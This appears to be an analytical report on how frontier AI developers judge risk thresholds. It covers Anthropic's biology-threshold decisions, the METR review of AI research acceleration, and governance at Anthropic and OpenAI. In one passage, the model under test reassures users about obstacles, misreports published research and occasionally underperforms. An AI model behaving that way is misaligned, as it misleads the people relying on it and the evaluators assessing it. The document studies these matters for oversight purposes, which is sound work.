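Only the last two tests concerned the upper threshold. Anthropic regards each as an early indicator of an ability that is necessary, but far from sufficient, for developing a new weapon. Such a test provides stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Suppose 95% of models over the threshold and 80% of recent models below it would pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, while a fail has a ratio of 0.25. Mythos 5.1 passed, so the tests could not rule out that it was over the threshold and gave only weak evidence that it was.

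The evidence from people was more mixed. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in fields next to their own. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

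The chemistry ratings have a mean of 2 and a median of 3, but neither is a good summary, and the reason the ratings differ matters more. If the third expert asked poor questions, the 0 is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could get. If that expert checked the answers more carefully and found them wrong, the two 3s are too high. Anthropic does not explain the difference. Until it is resolved, a cautious developer should give the 3s more weight, because an attacker needs only one way of using the model that works.

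Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had biologists from other fields. Every team had help from people skilled at using AI. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. This is the strongest published sign that the model could partly replace scarce expertise, although planning a defence is a different task from developing a weapon.

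Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the upper threshold. It gave four reasons, drawn mainly from the work with people:

- the model rarely had new ideas and kept returning to the same design;
- it accepted a user's framing and reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it;
- it sometimes misreported what published research had found;
- it gave guesses as firm figures and made plans that ignored stated limits, such as the number of staff.

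Most of the work with people used a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It occasionally refused or underperformed anyway, and Anthropic suspected that some of its weaknesses were worse than in the released model. Several scores on the two long virology tasks and the Virology Capabilities Test also came from this version, because those evaluations were prone to refusals. If it was weaker than the released model, both the work with people and those scores would have been too reassuring.

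Outside reviewers who read the published evidence agreed that the model was probably below the upper threshold, but they objected that the decision depended too much on a few people's opinions, since only three experts had rated the model's help with chemistry. They also wanted an independent organisation to check the judgment about biology, because Anthropic had already given outsiders access to test the model for other risks. They warned that slow expert reviews may become impractical as models improve faster.

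The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours to run its tools and a budget of a million tokens (word fragments). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million output tokens from the later Fable 5.2 cost $40, so a well-resourced team could easily afford a hundred times as many. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how the score changes with a larger budget. More chemistry experts would also help, because one person's 0 currently lowers the average from 3 to 2.

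### Safeguards below the threshold

Anthropic kept expanded safeguards on the model even though it had judged that the model had not crossed the upper threshold. It had done the same for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called its conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For the public version, the safeguards restrict biology research that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

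The two decisions can be consistent, because safeguards cost less than holding a model back and therefore have a lower action point. If safeguards cost S whether or not the model is risky, and prevent a share e of the harm, they are worth adding when p × e × H > S, or

p > S / (e × H)

With the values from the report's opening example (S = 0.2, e = 90% and H = 99), the developer should add safeguards once p exceeds 0.2%, though it would hold the model only if p were much higher. A developer can reasonably say that a model is probably below a threshold and still take precautions in case it is above.

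The loss S is real, though, and a developer can measure it better than most of the other numbers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. That made the model much less useful to biologists and students with harmless questions. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced these blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it still barred sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

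If S were proportional to the number of blocked questions, this change would cut it from 0.2 to 0.03 and lower the action point from 0.2% to about 0.03%. More precise safeguards are therefore worth using at a much lower level of suspicion, provided they still prevent as much harm. Anthropic also lets vetted organisations apply for Mythos, so some legitimate researchers can avoid the remaining blocks.

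### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026 and again judged it below the upper threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. In two research exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the less capable Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic wrote that the model still made subtle but pervasive errors of judgment, such as citing barely relevant research and overrating how new an idea was.

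The time saved rose by almost 80%, which suggests that the model speeds up research a great deal, but the low feasibility scores suggest that most of the resulting plans would fail. Feasibility is the more relevant measure if the threshold is about replacing a specialist who can tell a good plan from a bad one, and in that case Anthropic's conclusion is plausible. The 15 days matter more if the threshold is about how much faster an existing team of specialists could work.

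Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have put it above. Mowshowitz also doubted that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Without a stated score, each new model's improvement over the last can look too small to change the conclusion.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers keep their main thresholds but add warning levels between them. A developer would fix these levels in advance and tie each to something it can measure, such as the time saved or how much human correction the model needs. Once a model reached a warning level, the developer would have to add safeguards or justify not doing so. The proposal leaves the choice of levels to specialists. In an invented example, a developer might have to add safeguards when a model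 saves a team more than ten working days, and treat the upper threshold as crossed when non-specialists produce a plan that graders rate at 6 out of 10 for feasibility. Under these rules, Mythos 5.2 would have reached the warning level but not the upper threshold, so the outcome might have been much the same, but outsiders could have predicted it from the results.

### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

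Bayesian updating revises the probability that a model is over a threshold, but if a developer defines that threshold as a level of expected harm, it also needs to know how much harm a given test score implies. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by asking experts to translate scores into probabilities.

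Their scenario was a criminal group that breaks into a large company by email, installs malware and steals data or money. They studied only the malware step. Professional forecasters had estimated that a group without AI succeeds at this step 25% of the time. The researchers then chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts followed the IDEA protocol to estimate the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve.

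The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that had saturated Cybench. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misread the question.

The experts had worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. On the 42-minute puzzle, the final estimates were between 35% and 45% in one group and 27% or 28% in the other. One group thought criminals often lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real attacks involve many connected problems. Both groups had seen the same scores but disagreed about what they meant outside the test.

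This is why Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind "won't help". Tests that resemble real attacks more closely might help. The simulated 32-step network attack that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview completed in 2026 addresses part of the second group's objection, because its steps depend on each other. But the simulation can't show how well an ordinary criminal would use either model.

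The method had other weaknesses. The experts had only 15 minutes per task. They saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time. The question did not specify whether the model had to solve a puzzle reliably or only once. In their later methodology, Murray and colleagues defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten, and they gave experts more time.

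The later methodology also covers the whole scenario. Experts estimate how many groups attack, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a success causes. They do this first for a world without AI and then for models of increasing ability. If an attacker must complete every step, the probabilities multiply. If either of two methods is enough, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For example, if criminals get in by email 15% of the time and through a software flaw 6% of the time, and try both independently, they get in 20% of the time.

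Suppose ten groups make 20 attempts each per year, get in 20% of the time, and achieve their aim 20% of the time once the malware is running, and each success causes $5 million of damage. In this table, the chances of success at the malware step come from the pilot study and the damage follows from the invented numbers:

| AI model available to the groups | Success at the malware step | Damage per year |
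|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $10 million |
| Models current at the time of the pilot | 30% to 35% | $12 million to $14 million |
| A model that has saturated Cybench | 40% to 65% | $16 million to $26 million |

If society would accept at most another $10 million a year in damage, a model that saturates Cybench would be under the limit at the low end of the experts' range and over it at the high end. More puzzles would not settle the decision. A trial comparing how well moderately skilled people attack a practice network with and without the model would be more useful.

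Each estimate is also a range, so the last step is a simulation. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them to get the damage for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times. The developer can then say, for example, that there is a 10% chance that damage exceeds $30 million. Multiplying the top values of all the ranges would exaggerate the risk. If five independent quantities each have a 5% chance of exceeding their upper limit, the chance that all five do so is about one in three million. But if all five estimates are too low because of one mistaken belief, such as underrating what criminals can do with AI, all five quantities could easily exceed their limits together. Murray and colleagues therefore run the simulation on a Bayesian network, which can represent such connections if somebody includes them.

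A detailed simulation can make rough guesses look precise and can leave out whatever the benchmark doesn't measure. If easy access to a capable model doubled the number of attempts, the damage in every row with a model would double, a larger change than moving from one end of the experts' range to the other. Murray and colleagues ask experts about the number of attempts, but they still use a benchmark to indicate what a model can do, partly because benchmarks are cheap and apply to new models.

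Evidence from real attacks would help a developer estimate how many groups will attempt them and how much of the work they can automate. Jackson and colleagues describe a state-sponsored group that had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in November 2025. A report like that is a reason to raise both estimates, even if the model's benchmark score has not changed.

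## When the developer and outside reviewers disagree

A developer can weigh its evidence carefully and still reach a conclusion that well-informed outsiders doubt. This happened in 2026 over Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In November, after seeing a private version of that report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

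A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, which neither side believes has happened. The dispute is about the alternative test, a doubling of the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions in the policy that took effect in July:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research;
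- the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR calls this an early-warning threshold. A model can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low, so METR could agree with Anthropic about the risk from the July models and still doubt that they were below the threshold.

### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

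In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the new code in its production systems, and that the company had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR worked through the private figures, one leading indicator came out at 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

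METR was right about this, because a reader of the public version couldn't tell whether Anthropic's estimate was 1.2, which would be far from the threshold, or 1.97, which would be within any reasonable margin of error. The February staff survey had a similar flaw, because its lowest answer option covered every probability below 50%.

Anthropic's other published reasons mostly concern whether a model can replace a researcher. For Claude Mythos 5, it relied on its daily use of the model and listed mistakes that a competent employee would not make. For Mythos 5.1, staff answers to METR's own questions supported the view that the model couldn't reliably automate projects lasting several weeks. But a model that needs constant checking can still double the pace of research if it lets people run many more experiments, so evidence of its mistakes doesn't settle the dispute.

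Anthropic did estimate the pace elsewhere. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites two estimates from Anthropic's system cards. The one in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, is at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, and the one in the card for a Haiku model is about 1.7 times. The Opus figure is a minimum, so it doesn't exclude a doubling.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

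METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and what staff there told it.

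The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
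| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

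The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

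Readers can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

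Two weeks earlier, METR had published a lighter review under different terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. A reviewer with more access may therefore be able to publish only a smaller share of what it learns.

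There are still reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. By Mowshowitz's account, its team had not expected substantial acceleration and was persuaded by the evidence. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But METR has a reason to be lenient, because it depends on companies for access and noted that criticising redactions might reduce that access in future. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic cancelled one planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

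### The reaction in November

Brinsa cites a reply by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. McCandlish conceded that the redactions kept outsiders from easily checking METR's work, but defended the redactions, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

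Anthropic had also addressed the threshold in the filing for its share offering. Cotra quotes the filing, in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner gives a stronger account, in which Anthropic had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the policy's threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. A company that expects to meet the threshold very soon has therefore arguably met it already.

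Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra concluded from the published findings and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz found METR's results unsurprising and thought METR was implying that the evidence it couldn't publish made a stronger case than the published evidence. Mowshowitz also urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

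By then, all of them agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could still disagree about whether the speedup had crossed the threshold, since they could differ on the threshold's wording, the data, the cause of the speedup, or who had to prove what.

### Disagreement over wording

People measured the acceleration from different starting points, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) added another when it summarised METR's findings for the public.

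| Who | What they compared the recent pace with |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its policy | The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much |
| Anthropic, in August, according to Benzinga | The pace its research would have without AI |
| METR | The pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Scripps News | The pace a year earlier |

The answer can depend on the baseline. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong puts the recent trend in METR's graph at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15. But if Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year for long enough to count under its policy, the acceleration would be 29 / 18, or 1.6 times. This is plausible because Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

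Comparing with a world without AI can also give a different answer. If good ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, so AI might have doubled the pace relative to that world even if the pace had risen by only 60%.

METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks, while the policy's threshold is about overall capabilities. A model can improve quickly at tasks with a clear answer but slowly at choosing which experiment to run next.

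Anthropic could resolve most of this without new evidence by naming the index, the baseline period and the number of months the faster pace must last. It should do so before the next results arrive.

### Disagreement over the data

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or assumptions about test difficulty. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

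The lower figure for all developers is also hard to interpret. METR suggested that the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 would exaggerate the acceleration. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the combined trend may be the less reliable guide to Anthropic's progress.

Claude Mythos Preview was much stronger than the models before it, but it is also unclear whether Anthropic's models made a single jump or began a lasting period of faster improvement. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses two possible explanations besides faster research: Anthropic may have used more computing power than the trend would predict, or it may have tuned the model to its internal benchmarks.

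A one-time jump can look like acceleration. Suppose models normally gain 15 points a year, and one year a new, larger model adds another 8. That year's gain is 23 points, about 1.5 times the usual amount, even though the underlying pace has not changed.

METR rejected this as the whole explanation. Newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But there may have been both a jump and a lasting change. dprkay fitted trend lines that allowed for both and found a lasting acceleration of 1.6 to 1.7 times. dprkay suspects the true figure was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently.

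More time should settle much of this disagreement. Over the next six months, Anthropic's models would gain about 7.5 points at a rate of 15 points a year, or 14.5 at a rate of 29. Anthropic could let outsiders follow the trend by publishing the dates and scores of its unreleased models after a delay, when the information would be less useful to competitors.

The index may not remain good enough, since Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's tests of public models and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If models approach the maximum score, the measured pace will fall even if the true pace does not. Anthropic and its reviewers would need to add harder tests before that happens.

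### Disagreement over the cause

A confirmed doubling would not be enough, because the policy also requires AI to have caused it. In the AI Futures Project forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

If AI alone has to double the pace, this is below the threshold. With AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one, since 1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. A more lenient reading requires only that the total pace double, with AI as the plausible main cause. The policy's conditions, as Cotra summarises them, fit the lenient reading better, but a company could defend either.

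The 80% figure is a guess, which METR called substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share, though one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Faster hiring could explain a change of pace, but steady hiring can't, because it was already part of the earlier trend. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

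Cotra offers a way to check whether AI could have caused a doubling in the rate of progress. The check assumes that computing power for training keeps growing as before. If better algorithms supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total rate (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). If they supplied half, they must improve 3 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of researchers' work, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for a pace 2 to 3 times the original, which requires 4 to 9 times as much work. Since each further improvement is harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times as much work.

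That is close to the 12 times that staff reported in the Slack polls, but whether 12 times is enough to double the usual pace depends on the assumptions used. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that doubling it would take an uplift of roughly 40 times, far more than staff reported. Under Redwood Research's formula, staff would need to work only 5.3 times as fast, and working 12 times as fast would almost triple the pace, which is well above METR's estimate. Either staff overestimated their speed, the formula is too generous, or both.

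Counting code has a similar problem. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one of METR's *Notes* in July, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. Even if he is right, the company's AI progress didn't necessarily speed up by the same amount.

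A randomised trial inside Anthropic would provide better evidence than more polls. The company could take 40 comparable research projects, give half of them its newest model and the other half a model from a year earlier, and compare the improvements each group found using the same amount of computing power. This would slow some projects for several weeks and miss benefits that appear only when the whole company uses the new model. But it could show whether AI was a large or a small part of the acceleration, which interviews can't do reliably.

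### Disagreement over the burden of proof

Suppose both sides accepted METR's main estimate and agreed to ignore cause. If we treat the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a spread of probabilities around 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true pace has more than doubled. Whichever side has the burden of proof therefore fails to meet it, whether Anthropic has to rule out that it crossed the threshold or METR has to prove that it did.

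Much of the disagreement in August was about what to tell the public. Anthropic privately thought the acceleration might be above two, and METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, so their views of the facts were close.

Anthropic promised an affirmative case in 2024, but its risk reports now state whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold. A developer can honestly say it believes a model is below a threshold when it is only 55% sure, so a statement of belief is much less reassuring than an affirmative case.

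More evidence might make this disagreement irrelevant by moving the probability close to 0% or 100%, but it can't show who should bear the burden of proof while the probability is 40%. The developer has to decide that in advance by writing down how likely a threshold crossing must be before the developer acts.

### If in doubt, treat the threshold as crossed

One way to assign the burden of proof is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever there is doubt. This gives the developer a reason to investigate, because good evidence could free it from burdensome precautions. If it had to take precautions only after proof that the threshold was crossed, it would have a reason not to investigate. The rule also discourages secrecy, since evidence that outsiders haven't seen does little to remove their doubt.

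If any doubt is enough to count a model as over a threshold, thresholds are useless, because nobody can remove all doubt about a frontier model and every such model would count as over every threshold. "Doubt" has to mean a probability above some figure, and that figure should depend on the precaution.

As with safeguards on a release, a precaution is worth taking when the probability exceeds its cost divided by the harm it would prevent. This table sets the harm from an unnoticed crossing at 100 and uses invented values for the rest:

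| Precaution | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and analyse all critical development work | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Pay for regular outside review | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Stop using the newest model for capabilities research | 30 | 60% | 50% |
| Hold back the public release | 10 | 5% | Never |

If there is a 40% probability that the threshold has been crossed, the developer should log its work and pay for outside review, but not yet stop using the model for research. Logging and review together cost 1.5 units and prevent 30 units of harm if the threshold has been crossed. They would therefore be worthwhile even with almost 20 false alarms for every real crossing caught.

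Holding back a public release does little about this threat, because the developer's own researchers can keep using the model. Other concerns, such as misuse, may justify Anthropic's November pause on general releases, but a doubling of the company's research pace would be a poor reason for it.

Anthropic's policy mostly calls for modest measures at this threshold, such as logging, security research and outside review. The company had already invited METR in. Treating the threshold as crossed in August would probably have required little beyond what Anthropic was already doing, so the rule passes the test in this case. The rule would be much harder to defend if crossing the threshold required Anthropic to stop training new models.

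Anthropic has taken precautions under uncertainty before, including its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its expanded biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1. Precautions can burden users, as the biology blocks on Fable 5 did at first. Anthropic could relax those blocks later, which is a good reason to prefer reversible precautions while a dispute is unresolved.

A developer can treat a threshold as crossed without announcing that it has been. If it announces a crossing every time it thinks there is a 10% chance of one, people will stop paying attention, and competitors may speed up. It would be more accurate to publish a statement such as "We think there is a 40% chance that we have crossed this threshold, and we are taking the precautions for it."

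### Recording and resolving a dispute

METR's reviews provide part of a useful format. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examines each major claim separately, asks whether the developer has supplied enough information, and tries to indicate where its own conclusions depend on non-public evidence. It also assesses the reasoning and recommends ways to reduce the risk.

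But a review contains only one side's assessment. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic, in its August report, essentially conceded several objections and then left its conclusions unchanged. A joint record would make it easier to see when this happens. The developer and the reviewer could produce one like this:

1. They agree on a precise question, including the model, the date, the measure and the baseline.
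2. Each side privately writes down a probability and its main reasons, then shows them to the other.
3. Each side recalculates its probability using the other's assumptions, one at a time.
4. For each assumption that changes the answer, they name the evidence that would settle it, who will collect it and by when. If no evidence could settle it, they pass the question to whoever has the authority to decide.
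5. In the meantime, the developer takes every precaution whose action point is below the average of the two probabilities.
6. They publish both probabilities, the reasons for the difference, and a description of any evidence they have withheld, including which conclusion it supported.

The third step is the most useful. Suppose a developer puts the chance that it has crossed the threshold at 25% and a reviewer puts it at 60%. If the developer adopts the reviewer's baseline, its figure rises only to 28%. If it counts the whole acceleration instead of only the part due to AI, its figure rises to 57%. Nearly all of the dispute is therefore about how to read one phrase in the policy. The developer could rewrite that phrase in an afternoon, which would do more to resolve the dispute than another eleven weeks of interviews.

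Using the average in the fifth step gives both sides some influence over the precautions. If their probabilities are 25% and 60%, the average is 42.5%, which is enough for logging and outside review in the example above. Either side could exaggerate to move the average, so both should keep a record of how their earlier estimates turned out.

Readers could not check the withheld evidence from a published description of it, so someone who has no commercial interest and can see both the public and private versions should confirm that they give the same impression. Anthropic's August statement would probably have failed this check. Replacing "not yet by a factor of 2" with "slightly below 2, and possibly above it" would have fixed the statement without revealing technical secrets.

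The record should also be published quickly. METR's doubts about the models of 15 July became public on 5 November, almost four months later. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic's models improved as much in that time as they previously would have in more than seven months. A first version within two or three weeks, corrected later, would be more useful than a complete account of models that the developer has already replaced.

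## Who has the final say

METR could publish its doubts about Anthropic's AI research threshold, but it could not make Anthropic change its conclusion. Most people who supply evidence for a release can likewise only advise the few executives who decide.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance bodies |
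| Who else can block | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, for one kind of argument | The board's Safety and Security Committee | No separate body named |
| Who can only advise | Staff and outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group and outside experts | Outside experts |
| Dissent, under the company's own rules | Staff comments go to the board and Trust; outside reviewers publish theirs | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |

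### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment in each Risk Report is adequate and what to release. Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in its methods and evidence. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the officer. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decision and the comments. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer.

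The Trust is meant to be a check on the company. Its members are independent of management and investors and hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) explained when the economist Ben Bernanke joined in July. The Trust elects a majority of the board, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's share structure. It could therefore change who runs the company over time, but too slowly to stop a release planned for next week.

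The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same danger, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Requiring more approval for this argument makes sense, since every developer could use it to excuse itself. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy, so one of the two people constrained by this requirement may also decide whether it applies.

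Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Without such a request, the policy requires a review only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the AI research threshold and has also removed important information from the public report. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the second condition is met, but the first depends on Anthropic's own conclusion. So when Anthropic concluded in August that it had not crossed the threshold, the policy did not require an outside check of that conclusion unless the Trust requested one. METR's review still went ahead, but a better rule would require a review whenever Anthropic cannot rule out that a model crosses the threshold.

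Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, so their comments normally arrive after the decision. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, and they must say whether the removed passages bear on their disagreements. Anthropic also shows the full report to at least 200 employees. The trustees publish their own commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

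Employees who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously. At least one person who receives reports must be an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The board gets an update every quarter. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the channel also seems open to research partners and evaluation organisations, but covers only breaches of this policy.

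That limit matters for threshold decisions. Suppose a biologist at Anthropic thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is over a threshold, and the chief executive reads her comment, disagrees and releases the model. Nobody has broken the policy, so she has nothing to report. The yearly outside compliance check wouldn't help her either, because it covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. She could still speak publicly about safety concerns without breaching a non-disparagement agreement, but she couldn't reveal confidential details.

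### Advice and oversight at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its safety leaders, can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

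The committee gained firmer powers when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. According to Delaware's statement of the terms, the committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Another concession, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. Anthropic's policy gives no such instruction to its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer. But OpenAI's rule affects only decisions that reach the board, and a committee that meets occasionally depends on others to bring it the difficult ones.

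In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is too weak. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions but need not check every one.

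Reviewing a model in stages adds useful evidence. Employees use the model for real work before customers do, with access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code, while OpenAI monitors everything the model does. OpenAI then looks again at any alerts before the public release. This resembles a user trial, except that OpenAI looks for dangerous behaviour as well as what users like. Staff are unusual users, though, and their conversations would probably provide little evidence about dependence among lonely teenagers.

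The advisory group can only advise on launches, but it has the final say on one matter. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publicly disclose a safety incident, and if colleagues disagree, the group decides.

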